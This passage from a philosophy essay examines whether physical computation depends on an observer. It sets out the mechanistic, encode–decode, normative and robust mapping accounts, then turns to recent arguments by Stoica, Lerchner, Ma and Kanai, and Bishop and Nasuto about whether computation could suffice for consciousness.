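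But the examples don't establish this. Even if the device alone doesn't settle which computation it performs, something other than a person could. Whether a woman is an aunt depends on facts about other people, but not on anybody's interpretation of her. Similarly, the wiring of an arm might make a gate an AND gate without anybody observing it. The semantic view makes computation observer-relative only if content is. The voltages in a pocket calculator represent numbers because people use them that way. But if a state of a frog's brain represents flies because of how the frog evolved, neither that state nor any computation that depends on it needs an interpreter.

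In an earlier paper on why scientists treat the brain as a computer, Shagrir went further than his argument requires, writing that being a computer is "not a matter of fact or discovery, but a matter of perspective". He is more cautious in his 2022 book, where he argues that we can give up a strong form of objectivity about computation and still hold that scientists discover what physical systems compute. Functionalists can also respond to this view as they could to Searle's, by tying minds to the automata a system *implements*, which for Shagrir is a physical matter.

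## Function, use and information as tests, 2007 to 2025

Engineers can easily say which voltages in a chip count as 0 and which as 1. *Computing Mechanisms* (Piccinini 2007) traces this to what the chip's parts are for. Piccinini wanted an account that makes it a matter of fact whether something computes, counts calculators but not stomachs as computing, and allows that a computation can go wrong.

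A mechanism, in his sense, is a system of organised parts that have functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping is its function. A computing mechanism's function is to turn strings of digits into other strings by a general rule, and the result depends on which digits the string contains and in what order. A digit can be any kind of physical state, as long as the mechanism treats digits of one type alike and can respond differently to digits of another type.

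A memory cell in a pocket calculator settles near one of two voltages. It passes through the voltages in between when it changes, but the chip's parts are synchronized so that the rest of the chip responds only once the cell has settled. A halfway voltage therefore doesn't count as a digit. For Piccinini, calling the high voltages 0 and the low ones 1 only changes the notation.

A rock has no parts with functions, so it doesn't compute, and neither do the weather or the solar system. A stomach has a function, but it doesn't process a meal as a string, because chewing and digestive fluid soon destroy the order of the food. A device that produces truly random digits doesn't compute either, since it follows no rule. Even an automatic loom that runs a program doesn't compute, because it makes the same movements whatever thread someone feeds it.

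On this definition, a brain computes only if its signals are digits. According to Shagrir's *Review of Physical Computation*, this early version excluded analog computers, which work with continuously varying quantities, and some neural networks. Piccinini later relaxed the requirement, and his 2015 book, *Physical Computation*, includes both. On the later version, a computing system needs a function, a rule, and medium-independent processing. Processing is medium-independent when the rule depends only on certain differences in what the system works on, so that a system made of other materials could follow the same rule. Neurons compute on this version because all that matters is when and how often they fire. Shagrir remarks that none of these conditions is specific to a theory of mechanisms, and that defenders of very different theories have used them too.

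### Computing the wrong answer

Suppose a calculator with a damaged chip shows 54 for 7 × 8. If a computation is just the causal structure of what happens, as Chalmers holds, then the calculator has correctly computed some other function, one that gives 54 for 7 and 8. Piccinini objects that a theory of computation should make sense of the great effort that people who build and use computers put into preventing mistakes. On his account, the calculator's function is to multiply, and it multiplied wrongly. In *The Importance of Miscomputation*, he adds that designers, programmers and users cause other mistakes.

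He also wrote that a miscomputation occurs whenever a computing mechanism malfunctions. *Miscomputing Individualistically* corrects this with the case of a calculator with a dead battery, which malfunctions but doesn't miscompute, because it isn't computing at all. So we still need to know what the damaged calculator was computing when it showed 54. Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, answers that what a system computes depends only on the system itself, while what it *should* compute depends partly on things outside it.

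The damaged calculator was then computing a function that gives 54, though it should have been computing multiplication. This account is better than Piccinini's own definition, on which the machine is computing multiplication even though its answer is not the correct product. It also limits the role of purposes, which make 54 a mistake but don't determine what the chip did.

### Locks and sprinklers

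Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, argues that Piccinini's later conditions admit far too many systems. In a cylinder lock, a row of pins allows the cylinder to turn only if the key has the right heights in the right order. The lock responds to these heights and not to the key's colour, temperature or metal. This is its function, so it meets all the conditions and counts as a computing system.

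We could exclude the lock by counting a process as medium-independent only if somebody has defined its rule without mentioning any material, as programmers do. This would also exclude every natural system, because none comes with a definition. Maley concludes that Piccinini must either count locks as computing or deny that neurons compute. *The case against medium independence* (2024) explains why artefacts are easier. Engineers design an electronic computer to separate the voltages that matter from everything that doesn't, such as small changes in temperature.

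Maley's lawn sprinkler is a harder case for Piccinini than the lock. The lock compares one string with another, as a phone does when it checks a passcode, so even the strict definition of 2007 might include it. The sprinkler takes in water at a certain pressure and sends it out at a certain speed, depending on where the nozzle is pointing, and the colour of the water makes no difference. The 2007 definition excludes the sprinkler because flowing water isn't a string of digits, but Piccinini can't go back to requiring digits without also excluding analog computers and perhaps brains.

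He could reply that a sprinkler has to wet the grass, which no pattern of voltages can do, whereas gears could do the calculator's job. Maley answers that every physical system depends on some medium, and that neurons depend on voltage much as the sprinkler depends on water. Maley also describes the differential gear, which lets a car's two driving wheels turn at different speeds on a bend and which did arithmetic in old mechanical computers. He thinks only the gear in the mechanical computer computes, because only its rotations represent numbers.

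Piccinini can distinguish a gear in a car from a gear in a computer without appealing to representation. The car's gear has to deliver power to the wheels, while the computer's gear only has to turn by the right amount. But this makes the distinction depend almost entirely on what each part is for.

### Where a calculator gets its function

A heart's function can be explained by how pumping keeps an animal alive, but a calculator isn't alive, so its function needs another explanation. In 2007 Piccinini left open where such functions come from and relied on whatever functions biologists and engineers assign. He later argued, in the blog post *Does Computation Require Representation?*, that functions are causal contributions to the goals of organisms. On this account, a calculator has the function of multiplying because multiplying helps people get what they want.

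A reader objected that computation requires a mind to interpret it. Piccinini replied that "organisms have to be there", but that no mind outside the computation is necessary. Otherwise, he said, minds could not be computational, because each would need another mind to interpret it, and so on without end.

So this account still requires someone who benefits from the computation, but not someone who interprets it. The distinction works well for a heart pacemaker, whose chip works out when to send the next pulse and so keeps the patient alive even if nobody reads a number off it. It works less well for a pocket calculator, which helps people only if they look at the display and understand the digits. Interpretation is then part of how the calculator helps them, though not part of what happens in the chip.

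### Encoding and decoding

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, put the user into the definition. They wanted to settle whether unusual devices such as slime moulds and soap films really compute. For them, physical computing is the use of a physical system to find out how an abstract calculation would come out. Their example is the addition of the binary numbers 01 and 10:

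1. Somebody wants to know what 01 + 10 is. This is a question about numbers, not about any machine.
2. The user encodes the numbers by setting the voltages in two registers, with high for 1 and low for 0.
3. The machine changes physically, as the laws of physics and its wiring require.
4. The user decodes the final voltages by the same rule and gets 11, which is three.

The user could get the answer by working out the sum or by letting the voltages change and reading them. Using a computer means doing the second and trusting that it gives the same answer as the first, which requires a well-tested theory of the device. In an experiment, a physicist does both and compares the results. If they disagree, the physicist thinks the theory may be wrong, while an engineer in the same position looks for a fault in the machine.

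For Horsman and colleagues, a stone doesn't compute if we choose a calculation to fit it after measuring it, because we haven't used the stone to predict anything. Copeland made a similar objection to Searle's wall. But Horsman and colleagues go further than Copeland. They hold that even a stone with an excellent mapping wouldn't compute until something used it, because "Without the encode and decode steps, there is no computation".

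The computational entity is whatever does the encoding and decoding. *How to Compute Using Quantum Walks* (2020), which uses the same framework, describes it as the entity that "owns the computation". It need not be human or conscious. A student doing homework with a calculator is one, and so is an AI system that uses a calculator for sums it can't do internally. But the entity must be capable of the encoding, so a cat that walks over a keyboard and happens to type a program that solves a differential equation isn't itself solving the equation.

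People can also be parts of a computer rather than its users. Scientists have turned problems such as gene sequencing in ash trees into online games, whose players need not know what their moves stand for. The scientists encode the problem and decode the result, so they are the entities using the computer, and the players are among its components. If an AI system ran the game for its own purposes, the players would be part of the AI's computer.

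Horsman and colleagues deny that this makes computation subjective. We can find out by watching whether a student is putting information into a calculator, and two people who disagree about it can't both be right. They compare this to the question of whether the bee's waggle dance is communication, which scientists accepted in the 1960s only after much debate. This is fair, because computing becomes a relation between a device and its user, and relations can be objective.

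For a brain, though, we have to say what is using it. Horsman and colleagues allow that living things may process information. If nothing outside a brain encodes and decodes, then one part must do so for another, which sounds like the little man in the head that Searle objected to. This would be harmless, because in communication theory even a circuit or a photodetector can be the sender or receiver, and Horsman and colleagues accept the comparison. But a calculator's keypad turns key presses into voltages, and its display turns voltages into lit bars. If a photodetector can count as a receiver, it's hard to see why the keypad and display don't count as the calculator's own encoder and decoder.

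### A standard that machines can fail

Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, thinks the search for extra conditions is a mistake. He keeps the simple mapping account and accepts that nearly everything implements nearly everything. We can number the oxygen molecules in a patch of air in countless ways, he says, but nobody feels threatened by that, and a country holding a census still uses the one kind of counting it needs. Similarly, nobody thinks electrical engineering is in danger because mappings are easy to find.

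We can still learn a product we didn't know from a calculator, but not from a rock. Other philosophers use this difference to separate real computing from fake. Schweizer thinks it only separates useful mappings from useless ones, and that what is useful varies with our purposes and technology. *Who's afraid of unlimited pancomputationalism* takes a similar view and suggests asking which computational descriptions best serve science.

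"Normative" means relating to standards. If a chess player who is about to lose throws the opponent's queen out of the window, the queen falls as physics predicts, but the two are no longer playing chess. If someone sets fire to a desktop computer with petrol, the hardware still obeys the laws of nature but stops running Microsoft Word. Schweizer infers that, because physical laws can't be broken, a system can fail only by a standard that people apply to it.

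He then considers a device that passes 50,000 tests of addition but has a hidden fault that makes it go wrong on some larger numbers. He says there is no fact of the matter about whether it is adding with occasional mistakes or correctly computing a slightly odd function. Tucker's distinction gives a more satisfying answer, which is that the device computes the odd function but its makers meant it to add. Only what they meant it to do depends on anyone's wishes. Intel's Pentium chip, which Horsman and colleagues mention, had a fault in its design, so each chip worked as designed and still got some divisions wrong.

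Schweizer also attacks the requirement that a system support counterfactuals. A six-digit calculator can't add a million to a million, and no machine can add numbers of every size. So every adding machine fails infinitely many of the counterfactuals for addition, and he sees no principled way to say how many failures are too many. But we don't need to choose a cut-off, because the calculator implements a finite automaton that adds numbers up to a certain size, not addition for all whole numbers, and it can satisfy every entry in that automaton's table.

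His boldest claim is that causes don't matter either. He describes a small Turing machine that adds one to a row of 1s, and types out its tape at each stage, from two 1s to three. He claims that these typed lines physically implement the machine, whatever put them on the page. By this standard, the printed log of the BASIC countdown is a countdown too. He compares this to marking a logic exam, where a proof is correct if it follows the rules, however the student's brain produced it. But an examiner who learned that the student had copied the proof would deny that the student had worked it out, even though the proof is still valid.

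Schweizer accepts that scientists can carry out a computation to predict what a brain will do next, then check the prediction. He denies only that implementing the right formalism could by itself be enough for a mind, so it is not a problem for his view if rocks implement it too.

He argues against Piccinini that an artefact's purpose is "in the eye of the human beholder", and that talk of purpose in evolution is also a projection. He accepts that kidneys really filter blood, as Searle accepted that hearts really pump it, but contrasts kidneys with computers, whose inputs are symbols. The burning computer doesn't support this contrast, because a failing kidney also obeys the laws of chemistry. If failure always needs a human standard, so does kidney failure, but filtering blood would still be an objective process. Someone who thinks that a chip's voltages affect one another in an objective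 pattern can say the same about the chip.

### What the temperature gives away

Neal Anderson, an electrical engineer, and Piccinini took a different approach in their 2024 book, *The Physical Signature of Computation*. They call it the robust mapping account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it places three conditions on a mapping:

1. For every value of every variable in the computation, some part of the system has physical states that map onto it.
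2. The physical changes mirror the computational ones, as in the simple mapping account.
3. Each physical state that maps onto a computational state tells us exactly as much about the course of the computation as that computational state does.

The rock that seemed to go through the sequence 0101 in the morning sun meets the first two conditions but fails the third. Suppose someone looks at the rock during one of the four steps without knowing which.

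| Step | Temperature | Bit | Steps the bit allows | Steps the temperature allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 0 | 1 or 3 | 1 |
| 2 | T+1 | 1 | 2 or 4 | 2 |
| 3 | T+2 | 0 | 1 or 3 | 3 |
| 4 | T+3 | 1 | 2 or 4 | 4 |

A reading of 0 doesn't show whether this is the first 0 or the second, but a temperature of T+2 does. The rock's physical state therefore contains information about the run that the bit does not. In a real circuit that alternates between 0 and 1, voltages of 0.1 and 0.2 volts both count as 0, and neither shows how many times the circuit has switched.

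A rock would fail this test even if it heated itself with perfect reliability instead of being warmed by the sun. The test is therefore useful against Chalmers's clock and dial, which got around the requirement of reliable causes. The physical state [3, 1] shows that the clock is at its third step, while "state A" does not. In a review of *The Physical Signature of Computation*, Kersten (2026) reports that Anderson and Piccinini reject a construction based on Chalmers's in this way. The same reasoning seems to exclude the paper strip that was supposed to turn a simple box into a prime-testing machine, because the strip records every past input and the machine's state usually doesn't.

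It may also help with Shagrir's three-range device. If we read the device as an AND gate, low and medium voltages both count as 0. A low output means that both inputs were low, and so both 0, but an AND gate's output of 0 leaves three pairs of inputs possible. The exact voltage therefore carries more information about the past inputs than the bit does. The same problem arises when we read the device as an OR gate and the output is high. If the third condition covers the past as well as the future, the device robustly computes neither function and is better described with three values. Anderson and Piccinini say, in their reply to Marcin Miłkowski's commentary *Mapping robustly mechanisms out*, that claims of indeterminacy rely on mappings that violate the condition.

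But a strict reading might exclude too much. As a calculator's battery runs down, its high voltage may drop slightly from one step to the next, and an exact measurement would show how far the run had got. One could answer that the circuit doesn't need this drift, since it would alternate just as well on mains power, whereas the rock has no 0s and 1s apart from its warming. This answer seems right, but it brings back a question about causes that comparing information was supposed to make unnecessary.

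Anderson and Piccinini treat whether a system is usable as a separate question from whether it computes. A mapping is weak if it meets only the first two of their conditions. It is robust if it also meets the third, which requires the system to do all the computing itself, with none of the work hidden in the encoding or the reading of the output. It is strong if, in addition, agents could use the system to compute with inputs of their choice. Miłkowski worried about a mechanism too large for any conceivable agent to use. Anderson and Piccinini replied that such a mechanism would fail the test for a strong mapping but could still compute.

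A brain can therefore compute robustly without a user. According to Kersten, the authors explain cognition by neural computation and biological functions, but doubt that computation is all there is to consciousness. Kersten wonders whether the new account has made Piccinini's older one obsolete. The authors say that a mechanistic account can incorporate their conditions. The conditions would then determine which computation a system performs, and functions would determine which one it is supposed to perform.

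### A calculator with nobody left to use it

If everyone who could use a solar-powered calculator were gone, a branch could still blow against its keys, pressing 7, ×, 8 and =, and the display would show 56. On the robust mapping account, the calculator would have computed 7 × 8, because the people's disappearance would not change the information its voltages carry.

Horsman and colleagues have to say that the calculator hasn't computed anything, since a branch can't encode numbers and nobody will decode the result. Their later definitions soften this a little. *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015) defines a computer as a certain kind of engineered device, and computing as the *use* of one, so the calculator might still be a computer that is no longer computing. Horsman and colleagues also say that a device isn't computing if its user is gone before the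 decoding, which would rule out a case where a person pressed the keys and everyone vanished a moment before the display lit up. They compare such a device to an Egyptian inscription in the centuries when nobody could read hieroglyphs, which was only potentially a communication. But if one survivor came back the next day and read the 56, the calculator would presumably have been computing after all. Whether a chip was computing would then depend on whether someone read the result later. That is acceptable for communication, which needs a recipient, but it seems odd for a chip.

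Piccinini's answer depends on how long a function lasts. If a calculator has its function because it contributes to the goals of organisms, it seems to lose that function, and stop being a computing system, once those organisms are gone. He could avoid this by saying that an artefact keeps the function its makers gave it, but in *Does Computation Require Representation?* he bases functions on current causal powers, which makes that reply harder to give. Tucker's distinction implies that the calculator would go on computing the same function as before, but none of its answers would count as mistakes.

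On Schweizer's view, almost nothing is lost when no one is left. The mapping from voltages to numbers still exists in the mathematical sense, as do mappings from the branch and the window sill. Only the standard that made 56 the right answer and 54 a wrong one is gone.

The case of the last person alive differs from that of the calculator. Nobody else would be left to use that person's brain or hold it to a standard, but on Piccinini's account the brain would keep its functions because it serves the person's own goals.

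## Consciousness and the interpreter, 2023 to 2026

Several writers have recently combined a claim like Searle's about computation with a claim about experience, and concluded that no program could be enough for a mind:

1. Whether someone is in pain doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation.
2. Whether a physical system performs a given computation does depend on someone's interpretation.
3. So being in pain isn't performing a computation.

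The conclusion follows because, if being in pain were just performing some computation, the two couldn't differ in this way. Hardly anyone denies the claim about pain, so the dispute is over the claim about computation. Functionalists can accept that claim if interpretation settles only what we call a machine's states, but it threatens their view if the whole pattern they identify with pain depends on an interpreter.

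### One run, many readings

The physicist Stoica (2023) argues in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?* that a computer can't think of a definite number. If a program keeps its input in memory and the machine's clock never returns to an earlier reading, no run repeats a state, and runs on different inputs never share a state. Stoica proves that we can then reinterpret the end of any run as the end of a run on any other input.

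For example, a program that squares numbers might finish one run with 3 and 9 in memory and another with 5 and 25. Suppose we swap the names of these two final states, and of the two runs' states at every earlier step. Under the new names, the run that squared 3 counts as a run that squared 5. The renamed machine still follows the program's rules on every input, so Stoica's rereading supports the counterfactuals that Putnam's reading of a rock did not.

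But someone had to square 5 to write the new names, which was Copeland's complaint about Searle's wall. Stoica wrote a demonstration program to show that the other results are in the run. In it, two friends want to share three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin equally. The program gives each coin a plus or a minus, depending on who gets it, and adds up the signed values. A total of zero means the split is fair. The program checks only the split in which one friend gets everything, and its total is 60. For each other split, Stoica then multiplies the final state by a different table of numbers and reads off the result. The effect on the total is to subtract twice the value of the coins that change hands.

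| Coins that change hands | What the decoder works out | Total for that split |
|---|---|---|
| one 10-cent coin | 60 − 2 × 10 | 40 |
| the 25-cent coin | 60 − 2 × 25 | 10 |
| the 25-cent coin and one 5-cent coin | 60 − 2 × 30 | 0 (fair) |

The method works, but the run supplies only the 60. The decoder needs each coin's value and has to add up the values of the coins that move. Stoica considers the objection that his decoding undoes one calculation and then does another, and answers that the program applies the decoding directly, without those two stages. This answer doesn't help much, because the decoder still does the adding that distinguishes one split from another. He also says that reading off every result takes a separate decoding for each split, or 64 for these six coins.

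Stoica next imagines a server on which an AI checks the splits and comments on each total, for example that seven reminds it of Snow White. Clients with different keys decode the same final state into different totals and remarks. He concludes that there is no fact about which number the AI was thinking of. But under his formula, a client's key has to reverse the whole run, change the input and run everything forward again, so the key contains the AI, whereas the key in homomorphic encryption is short and does none of the calculating.

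He also rejects Chalmers's requirement that the parts of a computation correspond to parts of the machine. If the structures had to match, he says, no machine could imitate one with more symbols or internal states than it has, and there would be no universal computers. This shows only that the parts needn't match one for one. Structure may still matter, since a machine with two symbols can use a group of squares to stand for one square of a machine with nine.

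In the other half of his argument, Stoica says that if your mind were a computation, your brain would also hold every other mind that someone could decode from it. Most of these minds would have contradictory beliefs, such as that they live on the tenth floor of a one-storey house. You would almost certainly be one of them, yet your beliefs are fairly consistent. Stoica infers that someone who starts out undecided about whether the mind is a computation should become nearly certain that it isn't.

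Stoica's argument counts every possible decoding as a mind, and as equally likely to be yours. Functionalists who reject decodings that themselves do the computing have far fewer minds to count. Stoica admits that a consistent simulation of a person could go through the same reasoning and conclude that it was not a computation, which he calls a false positive.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, a paper from March of that year, asks where a computation's symbols come from. (Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, but he writes that the views are his own.) His argument has four steps:

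1. The abstract states in a computation, such as "red", are concepts. An agent forms a concept by picking out what many of its experiences have in common. A program can find clusters of similar data, but without any experience of red, a cluster is only a region in a space of numbers.
2. Computing requires a finite set of symbols. Voltages vary continuously, so someone has to decide which of them count as the same symbol and which concept the symbol stands for.
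3. Only an agent that already has experiences and concepts can do this. Lerchner calls this agent the mapmaker, because he thinks "observer" sounds too passive.
4. So consciousness has to exist before there can be any computation, and computation can't be what produces it.

Lerchner calls the work in step 2 alphabetization and distinguishes it from discretization, in which a circuit settles into a stable state, as when a transistor holds at 5 volts. Discretization is ordinary physics, and he accepts that it needs no mapmaker. He says the mapmaker is the whole living organism, not a little man in the head.

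If steps 1 to 3 are right, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that the first experience can't have come from a computation. Before there were conscious creatures, nobody could have made a map, so nothing was computing.

Lerchner supports step 2 with a device that goes through a fixed series of voltages. He says the series could be a melody, the same melody backwards, a stream of share prices or noise, depending on how the voltages are interpreted. One of his diagrams uses Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, which opens with the notes G, G, G, E flat. Suppose the device's voltages are 5, 5, 5 and 3. If 5 volts means G and 3 volts means E flat, the series represents the symphony's opening. If they mean 50 and 30 dollars, it represents a share price that holds steady and then falls.

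The backwards melody is harder to get than Lerchner suggests. Its notes are E flat, G, G, G, so 5 volts would have to mean E flat the first time and G the next two times. We could write a key with a separate entry for each moment, but that is Putnam's method again. We could also read the record backwards, but the device didn't run in that direction. The original melody and the prices both have three equal values followed by a lower one. So the voltages rule out some patterns, but they don't determine what the pattern represents.

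### Simulated leaves and real sums

Lerchner distinguishes simulating a process from instantiating it. A simulation manipulates physical tokens so that they track the process's abstract structure, while an instantiation reproduces the physical process itself. A graphics chip can simulate photosynthesis perfectly without making any glucose. A mechanical heart pumps blood but doesn't release the hormones that a living heart does. Lerchner uses this distinction to object to Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons with silicon chips. A chip that copies only a neuron's electrical signals leaves out its metabolism, which Lerchner thinks experience may need.

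These simulations do lack something, but others lack nothing important. A laptop that simulates a pocket calculator, for example, gives real answers. The LessWrong post *Computation enables action* argues that thinking is like this, because brains and computers both process information and can both act on the result, for instance by closing a hand or a gripper. The two sides disagree about whether *experience* is more like glucose or more like a sum, so neither example can settle the question.

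Lerchner's other argument for the distinction is that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything feels pain. He assumes that every physical event has a physical cause, so an experience can make someone say "I am in pain" only if the experience is itself physical. Functionalists can agree with all of this. A neuron also fires because a voltage crosses a threshold, but Lerchner would not conclude that pain has no effect in a brain. He would say that the pain consists in the brain's physical activity. A functionalist can say the same about a chip whose activity has the right organisation.

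He answers several objections in the paper:

- Some people expect consciousness to emerge from complex computation as wetness emerges from water molecules. Lerchner replies that wetness depends on what the molecules do, whereas a computation is a description, and a longer description is still a description.
- Neural networks may seem to work without symbols. He points out that they run on strings of digits from a finite set, and says that even an analog chip needs someone to decide which of its states is the output.
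- A robot's cameras and arms might seem to connect its symbols to the world. He replies that a weather model with live sensors doesn't become the atmosphere. The robot's program still works only on numbers, which a converter produces from voltages according to a scheme that people set up.

He adds, when discussing robots, that if running a program gave a robot experience, the chip would have to be capable of experience because of its material, whatever program it ran. That doesn't follow, because a chip does physically different things when it runs different programs, just as a brain does different things in sleep and in waking. Someone could hold that experience depends entirely on physical activity and still expect the program to matter, because the program determines which activity occurs.

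Lerchner allows that a non-biological machine with the right physical dynamics might be conscious, but says this would be due to its physical constitution and not its program. He doesn't say what the right dynamics are, so it is hard to see how he can be sure that highly capable AI will remain what he calls a "non-sentient tool". If his argument succeeds, it shows that a program wouldn't make a machine conscious, but it doesn't show that the machines running today's programs lack the right dynamics.

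The deepest objection is to step 1. *Computation enables action* reports Alex Bogdan's complaint that Lerchner treats having a concept as if it already required consciousness, which "risks deciding the issue by definition". The post adds that if the mapmaker's work is a physical process in a brain, as Lerchner says, he needs a reason to think this process isn't itself a computation. His reason is that computations need mapmakers, which is what he set out to prove.

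### Labels, groupings and scale

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, published in June, accept that nothing in a voltage record makes it Beethoven. They argue that Lerchner runs together three things people do when they describe a computation:

- They choose labels, such as G or 50 dollars for 5 volts. This is arbitrary.
- They decide where the system begins and ends, which of its physical states to group together, and which interventions to consider. A theory guides these choices, and experiments can show that they are wrong.
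- They settle on a scale, or level of detail. Once the other choices are in place, Ma and Kanai say, a rule can pick out the scale from the system's own dynamics.

The push-button lamp shows how a grouping can be wrong. Renaming ON and OFF as EVEN and ODD doesn't change our predictions. But suppose we group the lamp's states by whether the bulb is warm or cool, and predict that pressing the button always makes a cool bulb warm. A bulb that came on a moment ago is still cool, and pressing the button again turns it off, so it stays cool. The grouping fails because it puts cool bulbs that are on together with cool bulbs that are off, and a press affects them differently.

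Lerchner argues that calling a physical state an output already imposes an alphabet. Ma and Kanai expect someone to extend this argument to interventions, on the grounds that choosing which changes to make is also choosing an alphabet. They answer that a grouping, unlike a label, can be wrong about the system because it predicts effects that may not occur.

They propose two criteria that any computational property must meet if it is to be a candidate for explaining consciousness:

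1. The property must stay the same however we rename the system's variables. A triangle keeps its angles if we swap the x and y axes, but which side of a coin counts as "heads" depends on a convention.
2. The property must depend on how the system's variables constrain one another, and this must show in how the system responds when something changes one of them.

Meeting both criteria doesn't make a system conscious. A strip of two metals that bends as it warms meets the first criterion and part of the second, since it responds reliably to changes in temperature. It fails the rest of the second because, at that level of description, it has only one variable, which has no others to constrain.

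### Lookup tables and recordings

The second criterion is meant to exclude systems that only look right from outside. Ma and Kanai's example is a Hopfield network, whose cells settle into patterns stored in the connections between them. A very small one might have three cells, each 0 or 1, that update one at a time. A cell takes the value of the other two if they agree, and otherwise stays as it is, so the network always settles at 000 or 111.

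We can compare this network with two imitations. One is a lookup table that reads the starting pattern once, finds the final pattern in a list of eight rows, and displays it. The other is a recording of a run that ended at 000, and the recording keeps repeating its last frame. Suppose all three show 000 and someone flips some cells.

| System | After flipping one cell, to 001 | After flipping two cells, to 011 |
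|---|---|---|
| Network | returns to 000 | goes to 111 |
| Lookup table, read once | stays at 001 | stays at 011 |
| Recording | returns to 000 | returns to 000 |

Flipping two cells distinguishes the recording from the network, though flipping one does not. According to Ma and Kanai, the recording fails because its response to interventions doesn't come from the original mechanism, and the lookup table fails because its entries don't act on one another as the network's cells do.

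They are right about a table of final answers, but some devices that use tables should pass. Suppose a device keeps the pattern in three cells, looks up the next value of one cell in a table, writes it back and then consults the table again. Changing one cell affects what happens to the others, exactly as in the network. The test should be whether a device's earlier states help to produce its later ones, and they can do this by way of a table.

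Ma and Kanai apply the same test to the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most chatbots. Its internal activity doesn't persist from one session to the next, so they say it fails their requirement on that timescale, however complex each step is. They leave open whether digital hardware could meet the criteria in some other design.

Ma and Kanai are also cautious about theories whose variables are "beliefs" or "preferences". One such theory, Beautiful Loop, explains consciousness by a brain's model of the world and of itself. The voltages in a computer running such a model would affect one another whatever anyone called them. But Ma and Kanai say it is still open whether the belief variables belong to the system or only to the modeller's description of it.

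### Whether a shared type needs a mapmaker

Mark Bishop argued in 2002 that functionalism leads to panpsychism. In *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), he and Slawomir Nasuto reply to an earlier statement of Kanai's view, which Kanai had summed up in the slogan "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." That statement, made in an unpublished manuscript and a post on X, predates the June version of the two criteria, so the paper doesn't discuss that version.

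Bishop and Nasuto agree that the causes inside a particular machine are there whether or not anyone describes them. But functionalists say that a brain and a chip could have the same organisation. The organisation they share can't be the brain or the chip itself, so it must be a type, which is an abstraction. Studying the mechanism closely leaves fewer machines that belong to the type, but Bishop and Nasuto hold that someone still has to decide which ones do.

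They also use the gate that computes AND under one labelling and OR under the other. They concede in a note that fewer readings fit a circuit as it gets more complex. They maintain that what the circuit computes still depends on which voltage someone chooses as the dividing line.

The argument about types would also count against Bishop and Nasuto's own view. They think that consciousness depends on metabolism and on a kind of organisation in which the activity of the whole living system produces and maintains every component. They cite a mathematical proof that a system either has this organisation or lacks it, with nothing in between. On their account, an oak and a bacterium both have it, although they have few parts in common. So this organisation is a type too, and trees belonged to it long before any biologist defined it. If a shared living organisation needs no mapmaker, Bishop and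 Nasuto need another reason to say that a shared causal organisation does.

They identify each experience with a particular physical process, not a type of process, and they allow that different processes could be conscious in different creatures. They might offer this as an answer. But to tell whether a given process is relevant, as they propose to do, we need to know what makes a process relevant, and that will be something several processes can share.

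The same distinction applies to Lerchner's claim that a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event but makes no difference to the computation, because the mapmaker has decided to treat the two voltages as the same. In a working chip, the next transistor responds in the same way to both voltages. Engineers designed it to do so, but it would continue to even if they all forgot why. *Describing* the two voltages as one symbol requires a describer, but they have the same effect on the rest of the chip without one. Lerchner's only argument against this is that nobody could mention the shared effect without using a concept.

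Lerchner could insist that nothing is a computation unless its symbols mean something to someone. Ma and Kanai anticipate this and allow readers who use "computation" that way to treat their view as a different position. But then the argument that opened this section no longer applies to their view, because the organisation they care about isn't what Lerchner calls a computation.

Bishop and Nasuto have another argument that doesn't depend on types or mapmakers. Hunger matters to a living body because the body has to keep itself going, they say, but nothing would matter to a machine with the same pattern of causes. They mention a robot that Nasuto and others built, which took its commands from rat neurons growing on a set of electrodes. It showed no sign of agency or understanding, which they attribute to the lack of a whole living body around the neurons. The robot is weak evidence about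 experience, because nobody knows what signs of it to look for in a dish of neurons. But if experience does require metabolism, functionalism is false even if computation doesn't depend on an observer.

The philosopher Ron Chrisley points out that driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix, but it doesn't follow that a McLaren can't win one or that the car contributes nothing. Similarly, computation might be one necessary part of a larger set of conditions that together produce consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto reply that the physical processes alone would then produce consciousness, and "computation" would be only a label for some of them. Their reply again assumes that a computation is only a description. If it is a pattern of causes, saying that it contributes to consciousness is no odder than saying that the car contributes to a win.

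### Whether one grouping is right

Ma and Kanai show that experiments can rule out a grouping, but several may remain. Shagrir's device with three voltage ranges fits the truth table for AND, the one for OR, or one with three values, depending on how we group the voltages. None of the three makes a false prediction about the device in its own terms, so we can't choose between them by intervention alone.

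Ma and Kanai's rule about scale is supposed to help here. One version, taken from Erik Hoel, is to choose the description with the most effective information. We set the inputs at random, with every combination equally likely, and measure how much information the output carries about them. If the device is perfectly reliable, this is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each output. For AND, the output is 1 a quarter of the time, which gives about 0.81 bits. We can also divide each figure by its maximum for that number of input combinations.

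| Description of the device | Input combinations | Effective information | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| three values | 9 | 0.99 bits | 31% |
| AND | 4 | 0.81 bits | 41% |
| OR | 4 | 0.81 bits | 41% |

The description with three values ranks first by number of bits, which is the answer Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo gave, but it ranks below AND and OR, which tie, by share of the maximum. Both rules use only the device's own behaviour, and everyone who applies the same rule will get the same figures. But nothing about the device determines which rule to use.

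Ma and Kanai concede that the scale depends on the earlier grouping and on the choice of rule. They reply that the choice of rule depends on what consciousness is, and that researchers can test competing theories of consciousness. Some theories place it towards the back of the brain and others towards the front, for example, and these can be checked against what people report and how they respond when something disturbs their brains. A rule that did well in such tests could then be applied to a chip.

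This is a reasonable hope, but it changes what the experiments are about. We can show that a grouping of voltages is wrong by changing the voltages and watching the device, but this won't tell us whether the number of bits or the share of the maximum matters for experience, because the device will behave the same in either case.

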